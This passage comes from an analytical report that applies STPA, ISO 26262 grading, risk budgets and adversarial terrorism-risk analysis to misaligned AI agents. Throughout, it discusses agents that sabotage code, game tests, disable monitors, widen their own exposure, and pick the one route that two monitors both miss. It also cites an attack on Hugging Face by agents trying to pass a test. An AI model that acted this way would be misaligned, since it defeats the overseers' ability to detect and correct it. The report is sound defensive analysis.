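- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company uses the agent's output without effective independent checks.
- Automated tools alone filter important monitoring data before a person sees it.
- The safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond what the company has validated it for.
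- The agent works faster than the overseers can detect problems and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
- The company has come to depend on the system in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

None of the eight is defined by the agent's goals, so a company could check for all of them without first determining whether its model is misaligned.

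Carlucci and colleagues derive 22 unsafe control actions from the three controllers' seven commands, 16 by people and six by the agent. For example, the agent might write code with deliberate weaknesses or keep writing code after the engineer has told it to stop. The paper leaves the duration column empty for every command. That makes sense for a command that shuts the agent down, which has no duration.

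The finding they highlight is that the oversight team may shut down the agent too late, after it has already produced something harmful. No component has to fail for this to happen. The team might spot the problem at once but need approvals that take too long, or the warning might sit in a queue. A stop command works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the harm

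In the public documents behind the study, developers who specify the gap between the end of an agent's session and human review put it at around 30 minutes. Suppose the team then needs 10 minutes to decide and one minute to shut down the agent. In those 41 minutes, an agent that acted every five seconds could take 492 actions. The delay could be longer if the harm happens early in a session that lasts all day.

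STPA's separate type for late control actions is useful because it makes analysts measure the delays. A more accurate monitor won't help if its warnings arrive after the harm, and tests of the model alone can't reveal the problem because most of the delay comes from the company. Carlucci and colleagues' constraints point to better remedies, such as slowing down the agent or holding back its output until the overseers catch up. The researchers don't claim that any real developer has this weakness, since they lacked the operational data to check. Their study uses another method to examine safeguards that drift gradually.

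### Where a wrong goal belongs

For the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 scenarios and another instance group them into 35 general types. They checked the output themselves and describe the list as candidates, not as complete. None of the 35 types is named for an agent with the wrong goal. "Incentive misalignment" covers controllers who know the safe action but have a disincentive to take it, and the study links it only to commands that people give.

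The gap is clearest in the agent's own unsafe actions. The study links writing code with hidden weaknesses to just one general cause, a controller that has come to trust the controlled process too much. It links going beyond the assigned task to misunderstanding the task's scope or using information from the wrong context. These causes explain honest mistakes, and the closest the study comes to a wrong goal is a "completion bias", in which the agent has learned to put finishing a task ahead of stop signals. The study therefore includes sabotage as something an agent might do but offers no scenario in which the agent intends it.

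The handbook gives four general reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command: the controller breaks down, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, its process model is inadequate, or its control algorithm is inadequate. A wrong goal is different from a flawed process model. For example, an agent can know that its code doesn't work and submit it anyway because it passes the tests.

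"Inadequate control algorithm" is a better fit. The algorithm is how a controller chooses its commands, and the controller's goal affects that choice. In a simple device, the goal and the algorithm are hard to separate. A thermostat set to the wrong temperature has both a wrong goal and a wrong rule. But an agent that plans its own actions can have the right goal and plan badly, or plan well for the wrong goal. Classifying both as an inadequate algorithm groups two problems that need opposite treatment, because better planning helps when the goal is right and makes the agent more dangerous when the goal is wrong.

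Analysts can already make this distinction in STPA. In Thomas's more formal version of the fourth step, they ask why a controller that receives correct information would still give an unsafe command. His list of common causes starts with the controller's "responsibilities", including the end states it is trying to reach, and separates these from its process model and its way of making decisions. Responsibilities can be fixed in the design, selected as the system runs, or developed by the controller itself. The attack on Hugging Face would fall into the last group, since nobody assigned it and the agents took it up while trying to pass a test.

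The word "responsibilities" is still a little misleading for AI, because it normally means what somebody has assigned a controller to do. A misaligned agent may pursue a goal that nobody assigned, so a taxonomy of AI threats would do better to record the assigned goal and the pursued goal separately. The table shows how this would work for an agent that adds faulty code to a company's software.

| Cause | Why the agent added the code | Remedy |
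|---|---|---|
| Flawed process model | It had wrong information about whether the code worked | Better feedback |
| Inadequate control algorithm | It aimed for working code but chose a poor way to produce it | Better planning |
| Wrong goal assigned | Its developers rewarded it for passing tests, and the code passed | A better reward |
| Wrong goal pursued | Its developers rewarded working code, but it learned to aim for something else | Different training, or less access |

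The objection to these extra rows is that analysts may not be able to tell them apart. An engineer can read a brake controller's code to find its objective, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large AI model. An investigator who had only the faulty code might have to guess which row applied.

That problem is serious after an accident but less so before one. STPA doesn't require analysts to say which cause is most likely, and Leveson says it doesn't separate intentional causes from unintentional ones. A team can list all four causes and look for a constraint that helps with each, such as an independent test of all code before it enters the company's software. The team should still keep the rows separate, because an agent in the last row might have a reason to defeat the test.

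## Rating hazards by severity, exposure and controllability

In their study of a generic AI company, Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions but did not rank them because they had no operational data. A real company with such a list would have to decide which to deal with first. Carmakers make this kind of decision before a new model reaches the road. ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, was published in 2011. It gives each dangerous event a grade from A to D, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how much care engineers must take over the parts that could cause it.

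### How the grade is calculated

Engineers grade hazardous events, each of which is a malfunction in a particular situation. If a car's steering turns without warning, it might dent a door in a car park but kill someone on a motorway, so the two events get separate grades. Each event gets a class for severity, exposure and controllability. The classes below follow a list that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) took from the standard.

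| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

Exposure is the chance that the car is in a situation where a steering failure would be dangerous, not the chance that the steering fails. Motorway driving is common, so its exposure class is high even if the steering rarely fails.

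Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the grade depends on the sum S + E + C. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. An event with a lower sum gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary good engineering. The same applies if any class is zero, which means that the event injures nobody (S0), the situation almost never arises (E0) or drivers can generally control the event (C0). Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A, and the other 18 give no grade.

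In Lohn's examples, an airbag that inflates for no reason is graded D, a brake light failure is graded B, and a failure of the rear lights on both sides is graded A. Engineers then write a safety goal for each graded event, such as preventing unintended steering, and every component that serves the goal takes on its grade. Independent components can instead share a goal, each built to a lower grade. For example, two built to B can together satisfy a goal graded D.

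### Grading without a failure probability

The main argument for this system is that engineers don't have to estimate how likely the malfunction is. They can count how often a type of bearing breaks, but Schildbach explains that software errors usually come from wrong requirements or coding mistakes, which stay in every copy until the right conditions trigger them. According to the aviation software standard that Lohn cites, engineers cannot quantify such errors as they would random hardware faults. ISO 26262 instead requires engineers to judge the consequences and follow a stricter development process where the consequences are worse. The grades include target failure rates for hardware, but these follow from the rating, so engineers don't need to know them beforehand.

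The same approach is attractive for misalignment, because nobody can give a reliable probability that a particular model will sabotage its work. A safety team could still work out how much harm sabotage would do, how often the model works where it could do that harm, and whether anyone could stop it in time. The team would then take more care over an agent that runs a hospital's drug pumps than over one that writes advertisements, even if both used the same model.

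### Three ratings of an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent adjusts the drug pumps in a hospital's intensive care unit. The hazardous event is the agent setting a lethal dose when no nurse has to confirm it. The three ratings below are illustrations, not published assessments.

| Arrangement | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes doses without confirmation every night | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
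| A nurse confirms every change, except during rare network failures | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | A |
| As in the row above, but the agent can restart the network whenever it likes | 3 | 1 or 4 | 3 | 7 or 10 | A or D |

In each case the dose is fatal and acts too fast for anyone to intervene. The grade of A in the second row is reasonable if network failures come from faulty cables, because the hospital can look up how many minutes a year the network has been down. Those records are not enough to rate exposure in the third row, where the only change is that the agent has permission to restart the network. The agent might find that nurses are slow to confirm doses and that a restart lets it keep to the schedule. If it restarted the network every night, the exposure class would be E4 and the grade would be D.

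Before AI agents existed in their present form, engineers working on self-driving cars had recognised that the situations an automated car meets depend on its own earlier decisions (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020, *The Quantitative Risk Norm*). If its brakes weaken, the car can slow down and leave more space, so it rarely needs to brake hard. An engineer who treats the frequency of hard braking as a given fact about the world therefore reasons in a circle. Warg and colleagues had in mind a car that avoids danger, but a misaligned agent's decisions could just as easily make a dangerous situation more common.

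One remedy is to base the exposure class on the situations an agent's permissions would let it bring about. The hospital would use E4 until it took away the agent's ability to restart the network. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends managing the threat through an agent's deployment context, permissions and "affordances", meaning the opportunities its environment offers it. But an agent with general tools, such as the ability to run any command on a computer, could bring about so many situations that nearly everything would be rated E4. Analysts would also have to think of each way the agent could bring a situation about.

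### One death and a million deaths

The severity scale stops at S3, which is sensible for cars because a single crash seldom kills more than a few people. But it puts an agent that causes one fatal crash in the same class as an agent that helps to start a pandemic. The sum can then rank them in the wrong order. For example, a pandemic that kills a million people is rated A if the agent could start it only in a rare situation, while a fatal crash that nobody can prevent in everyday traffic is rated D.

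A longer scale could add one class for every tenfold increase in deaths. If S3 meant about one death, a million deaths would be S9. The pandemic's sum would be 9 + 1 + 3 = 13, three more than the crash. That three-point difference makes sense if the steps on the exposure scale are also roughly tenfold, because harm a million times greater in a situation a thousand times rarer makes the risk about a thousand times greater.

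Adding severity classes would not be enough. The exposure scale would also have to cover rarer situations, because the system now excludes any event whose situation "almost never" arises, however many people it would kill. The system would also need grades above D. Lohn gives a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours for D, but warns that this is only a rough guide to what the grade means. If a company ran a million copies of an agent all year, they would work for 8.76 billion hours and, at that rate, fail about 88 times. A society might tolerate that if each failure caused a minor crash, but not if each caused a pandemic.

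Even a long severity scale based on deaths would miss some of the losses that matter most. It would put wars that kill 99% and 100% of humanity in the same class, though Parfit thought the difference between them was enormous. Permanence therefore needs its own rating. The scale would also have to count more than injuries, because ISO 26262 excludes damage to property. Under its rules, the July 2026 incident would be S0 and get no grade, and so would gradual disempowerment as long as nobody was hurt.

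### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 defines controllability as whether a driver can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Schildbach specifies an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training. The passengers in a fully automated car might be blind or unlicensed, so nearly every event rises to C3. At C1, only three of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure get a grade, compared with nine at C3. Engineers then have to take expensive precautions against many more events, and controllability no longer helps them prioritise.

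Shutting down a faulty function also becomes less useful. The standard largely assumes that the car is safe once the function is off. If stability control shuts down, the driver is still steering, but if an automated driving system shuts down at speed, nobody is. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can be unsafe for the same reason.

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is a rare published example of how engineers can rate hazards when a vehicle has no driver. The vehicle follows road workers along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Because nobody is on board, the engineers based controllability on what the surrounding traffic could do. They initially gave a D to the goal of keeping the vehicle from crossing into the traffic, and this rating would have applied to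 its sensors, software and steering.

Stolte and colleagues then added a separate goal of limiting how sharply the vehicle could steer. With this limit, a faulty vehicle would enter the motorway lane more slowly, giving other drivers more time to avoid it. The steering limit received the D rating instead, and the goal of staying on the hard shoulder fell to B, as did the complicated software that served it. They relied purely on expert judgement for severity and controllability, so another team might have chosen other classes, but the idea doesn't depend on the exact grades.

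AI developers could likewise put their strictest requirements on a simple limit and looser ones on the model, which is much harder to verify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar approach. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes cut off from the internet. A network boundary is less reliable than a steering stop because a capable agent may find a way through it, so OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes.

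A proposal from June 2026 would give engineers two things to measure where there is no driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, divide controllability into transferability and predictability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. Predictability is how well people nearby can tell what the vehicle is about to do before they have to react. Each has four classes from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and the combined class is

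C = min(3, T + p)

Here T is the transferability class, and p is a penalty of 0 for the two best predictability classes, 1 for the next and 2 for the worst. A vehicle with a fairly reliable backup (T1) whose movements sometimes confuse pedestrians (P2) would therefore be C2. Shinde and colleagues call the formula illustrative and offer the result as evidence to supplement the official class, not replace it.

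Two of their rules would be useful for AI even if the formula is not used. One is to compare the backup that engineers designed with the backup that tests support. A car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so where parked lorries block it. In July, OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the agents but mostly didn't know that they needed to use it. The other rule forbids counting a backup twice. A developer who gave an agent a lower controllability class because a monitor watches it could not also cite that monitor as the precaution required for the remaining risk.

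Predictability is harder to transfer. An agent that concealed its aims would seem predictable until it acted on them.

### Budgets instead of grades

Warg and colleagues would abandon the three ratings for automated driving and begin with a budget. Their Quantitative Risk Norm sets the highest acceptable frequency for each class of consequence, from frightened pedestrians to deaths. Engineers sort all possible incidents into types that don't overlap and work out how often each type leads to each consequence. For every class of consequence j, the total has to stay within the budget:

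f(1, j) + f(2, j) + … + f(n, j) < F(j)

The term f(1, j) is how often incidents of type 1 lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the acceptable frequency of that consequence. Suppose an AI company accepts at most 10 thefts of private data per billion hours of its agents' work. In that time, the agents break into other companies' systems 40 times through software flaws, and a tenth of these intrusions end in theft. They also get in 20 times with stolen passwords, and half of those intrusions end in theft. The total is 4 + 10 = 14 thefts, which is over the limit of 10. Halving the number of stolen-password intrusions would bring the total down to 4 + 5 = 9.

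This method works much better for an agent that creates its own opportunities. A theft counts against the budget whether a network failure happened by chance or the agent caused it, and whether the theft resulted from a coding mistake or a wrong goal. Warg and colleagues admit that people may object to a document that states how many deaths are acceptable, but reply that existing standards also allow some deaths, though less openly.

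Budgets require frequencies that engineers could do without under ISO 26262. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a disaster happens less than once per billion hours, a developer would need about three billion hours of testing without a disaster. Schildbach says that brute-force testing won't work even for cars, partly because, strictly speaking, engineers shouldn't change the system while the tests run. For AI, the testing would have to start again with each new model. Budgets therefore suit frequent, moderate harms such as small data leaks, for which a company soon has real figures, and are least useful for the catastrophes that most worry people who study misalignment.

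### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Warg and colleagues describe an automatic emergency brake in a car with a pedestrian in front and a heavy lorry close behind. The brake can work as its designers specified and still cause a collision with the lorry. The car industry addressed such cases in another standard, ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022. It covers harm from functions that work as intended but aren't good enough, for example because a camera can't see well in low sun.

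Misalignment falls on both sides of this division. The coding agent that submits useless code because it passes the tests has a faulty specification, which ISO 21448 covers, if its developers rewarded passing tests. If they rewarded working code, the agent's behaviour departs from their intent and would count as a malfunction under ISO 26262. Neither standard covers malicious attacks, which car engineers treat as a security matter. An agent that disables its own monitor behaves like an intruder, even though it is the product the engineers are supposed to make safe.

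A developer often won't know which of these descriptions is right, so the rating should not depend on the answer. Warg and colleagues avoid the choice for automated cars by defining the function as driving safely from one place to another, which makes all unsafe driving a deviation. An AI developer could define its agent's function as helping people without harming them. One analysis would then cover both kinds of misalignment, but engineers would still have to work out what the definition required in each case.

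### Scales for AI

Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control (deviation, bounded and strict), based on ratings of severity and persistence. These resemble the ratings used for cars, with persistence being close to controllability. They deliberately left out likelihood.

Their severity scale extends to catastrophes, from 0 for a loss of one dollar to 100 for a loss of $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase in loss adds about seven points. They set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event. In the 130 works they reviewed, only 12 loss-of-control scenarios had enough detail to estimate a cost. The cheapest would cost $30 billion, so none of them is a deviation.

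The persistence scale adds less information than it seems to. Stix and colleagues could not easily put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both ratings, and each scenario scores the same on both. They considered the two roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, but in other cases they would differ. An agent might crash a stock exchange for an hour and cost investors $5 billion, while another copies itself onto thousands of computers, does little damage and cannot be removed. On this scale the crash would score 66 for persistence and the copying agent close to zero. A measure of time, such as how many days people would need to stop the harm, would distinguish the two cases.

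AI developers mostly rate what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. The previous version also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, argues that those levels were useful for comparing models even though they hardly restricted what the company could release.

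Like an ASIL, a capability threshold doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave. But the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework connected its thresholds only weakly to misalignment. It treated evading safeguards and deliberate underperformance as research topics and set no thresholds for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, observed that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

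OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, does have a scale for loss of control. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Like S3, this definition sets a minimum but doesn't distinguish between levels of harm above it. The three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory, depend on how well a model works by itself and how well it deceives. A tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade monitoring. A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts, and nobody can reliably tell whether it is escaping control.

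If each tier combines general capability with the ability to evade monitors, a model that is mediocre at most work but very good at evasion fits no tier. That model might be more dangerous than a highly capable one whose reasoning staff can follow. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by rating its factors separately.

| Scale | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Injuries, up to one or more deaths | How often the situation arises | Whether a driver or other people can avoid the harm |
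| Stix and colleagues' degrees | Economic loss, up to extinction | Not rated | Persistence, with the same figure as severity |
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe harm as a minimum | Not rated | Not rated |
| Loss-of-control tiers (2026) | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion as a minimum | Not rated | Ability to evade monitoring |

None of the three AI scales in the table accounts for exposure, so a model in a sealed laboratory gets the same rating as an identical one with internet access. By November 2026, OpenAI had in practice moved beyond its scales and was judging its protections in light of both a model's capabilities and what the model could access.

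OpenAI also has a rule for uncertain cases that would improve an exposure rating: it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. *Path to Astra* confirmed these abilities on September 1, explaining that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the same rule, the hospital in the earlier example would rate the network failure E4 until it had ruled out that the agent could cause one.

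Other developers' scales differ in what they rate. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" and aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026, it added a further set of tracked levels in some areas. Anthropic estimates the likelihood of misalignment directly, but in words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report also considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, which ISO 26262 does not. Using words is more honest than making up a percentage, though readers may disagree about how unlikely "very unlikely" is.

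Anthropic has also applied a threshold to a trend across models rather than to a single model. In November 2026 it told US regulators that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build. The company thought its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. An ASIL applies to a fixed design, and engineers can repeat the rating when the design changes. Rating a trend gives a company more time to prepare, but makes the rating depend on the accuracy of the forecast.

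In December 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. This would make controllability a condition for going further, whereas in ISO 26262 a car that nobody can control only gets a higher risk grade.

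## The objection that an adaptive agent is not a passive hazard

Worn brakes, icy roads and coding errors are passive hazards, meaning that their behaviour does not change in response to the measures people take against them. This is why carmakers can grade a brake fault. An adaptive agent chooses its actions partly in response to those measures, like a burglar who sees a new lock on the front door and tries the windows. If a misaligned AI resembles the burglar, schemes designed for passive hazards could give the wrong answer even when engineers apply them correctly. Terrorism risk analysts debated this problem in detail in the 2000s.

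### The review of the US bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would release them. The model was an event tree, a branching diagram in which each branch is a possible next event with its own probability. Nuclear engineers use event trees to study reactor accidents. In the DHS version, experts estimated how likely terrorists were to pick a given target or pathogen, much as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake.

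DHS asked the National Research Council (2008), which gives the US government independent scientific advice, to review the model. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, the council's committee listed mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until it had fixed these problems. Its more basic complaint was that terrorists choose what to do, so the probability of their choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

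If the government buys enough anthrax vaccine for everyone, a model with fixed inputs will show an anthrax attack as less deadly but just as likely. The committee wanted analysts to start from what the terrorists want, know and can afford, and to work out how they would respond to learning about the vaccine. They might well switch to another pathogen. The committee also advised DHS to drop the stage of the tree on repeated attacks, partly because the first attack would change every assumption in the model.

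*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five of the committee's members, applies the DHS method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example benefits from hindsight, and a low probability for one plan among thousands can be correct. But when a group picks its target and weapon to suit each other, the two choices are neither independent nor random.

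### Two routes and one guard

In a small example, two routes lead to a loss of 100. In the past, 90% of attempts have used the first route and 10% the second. A full-time guard on the first route stops 90% of the attempts there, but if the guard divides the time equally between the routes, he stops 45% of the attempts on each.

| Where the guard is | Expected loss from a passive hazard | Expected loss from an agent that picks the weaker route |
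|---|---|---|
| First route only | (0.9 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.1 × 100) = 19 | 100 |
| Split between both | (0.9 × 0.55 × 100) + (0.1 × 0.55 × 100) = 55 | 55 |

The guard should stay on the first route if the hazard is passive. But this is the worst arrangement against an agent that picks the weaker route, because the agent will use the other one. The past figures are accurate, but they come from a time when nobody was guarding the first route.

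The reversal depends on the agent knowing where the guard is and being able to use either route. An agent that couldn't see the guard and kept to its old habits would still cause an expected loss of 19. An agent that wanted something only the first route led to would cause a loss of 10 if the guard were on that route and 55 if the guard were split between the two. An intelligent agent without information or alternatives may therefore behave much like a passive hazard.

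A defender may not know which kind of hazard it faces. If q is the probability that the agent picks the weaker route, guarding only the first route has an expected loss of 19(1 − q) + 100q, or 19 + 81q. This exceeds 55 when q is more than 4/9, so a defender who thinks the chance of adaptation is above about 44% should split the guard.

### What the attacker knows

Many US agencies and companies ranked terrorist threats with a simpler formula:

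Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack would succeed, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the three factors are often correlated, that risks calculated this way can't simply be added together, and that the scores don't show how best to divide a budget.

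An analyst can easily miss the correlation between when attacks happen and how vulnerable the target is, and so underestimate the risk. Suppose a building is badly guarded on half of all days, when 80% of attacks would succeed, and well guarded on the rest, when 20% would. An analyst who tests it on random days will put its vulnerability at 50%. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the analyst would estimate the chance of a successful attack at 5%. But attackers who wait for a badly guarded day succeed 80% of the time, so the true chance is 8%.

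*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples in which the estimate itself changes the risk. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the list avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and so carries out the third. A different attacker might choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then be as accurate as the experts', because the attacker would choose whatever was ranked first.

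Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker knows no more than the defender, it will choose B, and protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, it will switch to A whenever B would fail. Protecting only B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting both now saves 576,000, so it becomes the better defence even though the defender has learned nothing new about either attack.

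Historical data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invented a record of attacks that looks like this:

| Attackers | Successful type A attacks | Successful type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the first row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes the elite attackers towards type B, the share of successful attacks will go up. An AI company could make the same mistake if its incident log combined capable models with weak ones.

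Defenders of the formula, led by Barry Ezell, replied that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for facts that only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but invented examples can't show how often the formula misleads people in practice, and Ezell reasonably argued that the alternatives also needed testing.

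### Working out the opponent's choice

The alternatives come from adversarial risk analysis, which models the opponent's choice instead of asking experts to estimate its probability. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) accept that ordinary probabilistic methods have worked for natural and engineering hazards, but they want a different model for terrorists and hostile states, which can observe a country's vulnerabilities.

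The council's report described three such models in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. One redraws the event tree from the terrorists' side, so that their decisions become choices that maximise damage, while the government's actions are uncertain events. Another is a game-theory model in which the consequences vary at random. The third has three steps: the government pays for defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. In symbols, the government chooses the defence d that gives

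min over d of max over a of [damage(d, a) − max over m of mitigation(d, a, m)]

where a is the attack and m is the response afterwards. In the two-route example, which has no response stage, the attacker would cause a loss of 100 if the guard stayed on the first route and 55 if the guard was split, so the calculation recommends splitting.

The models usually assume that the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. The council's committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual to support this assumption, and added that the defender would do better than predicted if the terrorists wanted something else. The loss would indeed be lower than predicted, but the recommended defence might still be a poor one. With the guard split, an agent that wanted only what lay at the end of the first route would cause a loss of 55. That is below the predicted worst case of 100 for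 the other arrangement, but far above the 10 that the defender could have had. This matters for AI because a misaligned agent may have no interest in doing harm, and defenders have no equivalent of the captured manual to show what it wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were apparently trying to pass a test.

When an attacker's goals or information are unknown, Brown and Cox suggest considering a set of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. They also suggest spending more on resilience, which helps whichever attack occurs.

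Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, apply the argument to large language models. They consider it impractical to list and quantify all the risks of systems built on these models, especially when adversaries adapt. They also want designers to treat the models as possible adversaries. They catalogue more than 100 strategies that don't need probabilities, including decoys for intruders and random changes to defences.

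In the two-route example, a guard who secretly picked one route at random each day would also hold the expected loss to 55, because the agent would run into the guard half the time. This would work better than splitting the guard's time between the routes if walking between them wasted time. The evidence for the catalogue as a whole is limited. An earlier study applied it to one system's tendency to make things up and judged 15% of the strategies both highly promising and new to the project, but did not test them against an adversary.

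### Hazards that evolve without a plan

Some hazards fall between passive hazards and adaptive agents. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so the infection changes in response to treatment even though no bacterium chooses its actions.

Suppose that attempts on the two routes reproduce like bacteria. Those that get through produce new attempts on the same route, and the total number stays the same. With the guard on the first route, nine of the original 100 attempts get through there and ten get through on the second. The second route's share of attempts therefore rises from 10% to 53% in the next round, and the expected loss rises from 19 to 57, then to 93 in the round after that. Splitting the guard between the routes would give an expected loss of 55 in every round. The total expected loss from guarding only the first route is therefore lower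 over two rounds but slightly higher over three (169 against 165).

| Grade of adaptation | What changes after a countermeasure | Example | Loss per round with the guard on the first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing | A worn brake | 19 every time |
| Evolving | The mix, as some variants survive | Drug-resistant bacteria | 19, then 57, then 93 |
| Strategic | The plan, sometimes in advance | A terrorist group | 100 from the start |

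The difference between the last two grades matters for monitoring. With the first, a defender who counted attempts would see them increase on the second route and could move the guard. But a strategic agent might use the second route on its first attempt, so there would be no trend to notice.

The same danger can fall into different grades depending on how it arose. Drug resistance that develops in a hospital is a product of evolution, but a group that engineers it to get around a government's stockpile of antibiotics is acting strategically. One of the 28 biological agents in the DHS model was a type of anthrax engineered to resist several drugs.

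An AI system could be a passive, evolving or strategic hazard. A model that misreads dates is a passive hazard. If developers train a model against the bad behaviour their monitor catches, the bad behaviour it misses is more likely to survive. This is evolution, and it doesn't require the model to plan. An agent that works out what the monitor misses and acts on it is a strategic hazard. Experiments are needed to find out how far present models do any of this. Gradual disempowerment is mostly an evolving hazard, because competition removes firms that hold back from automating, and a rule against automating one kind of work would favour firms that found a way around it.

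### What breaks in a taxonomy

The objection applies most clearly to fixed likelihoods. When a taxonomy marks one threat as common and another as rare, those labels reflect what happened under the old defences. Exposure ratings have the same weakness, since an agent may be able to create a situation that was rated as rare.

Safeguards can also fail together even when nothing connects them. Suppose there are 100 ways to sabotage a piece of software, two monitors each miss ten of them, and only one way gets past both. An agent that chose at random would escape detection 1% of the time. That is the product of the two miss rates (0.1 × 0.1), so the monitors would pass a test for statistical independence. But an agent that knew what the monitors missed would choose the one way that gets past both and escape every time.

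A countermeasure can also shift agents' behavior from one category to another. If a company fixes the software flaws its agents have been using to steal data, the agents may start using stolen passwords. Someone who looks only at the "software flaws" category will see thefts fall to zero and report a success. The company needs to count thefts of every kind before and after the repair, including any that fit no existing category.

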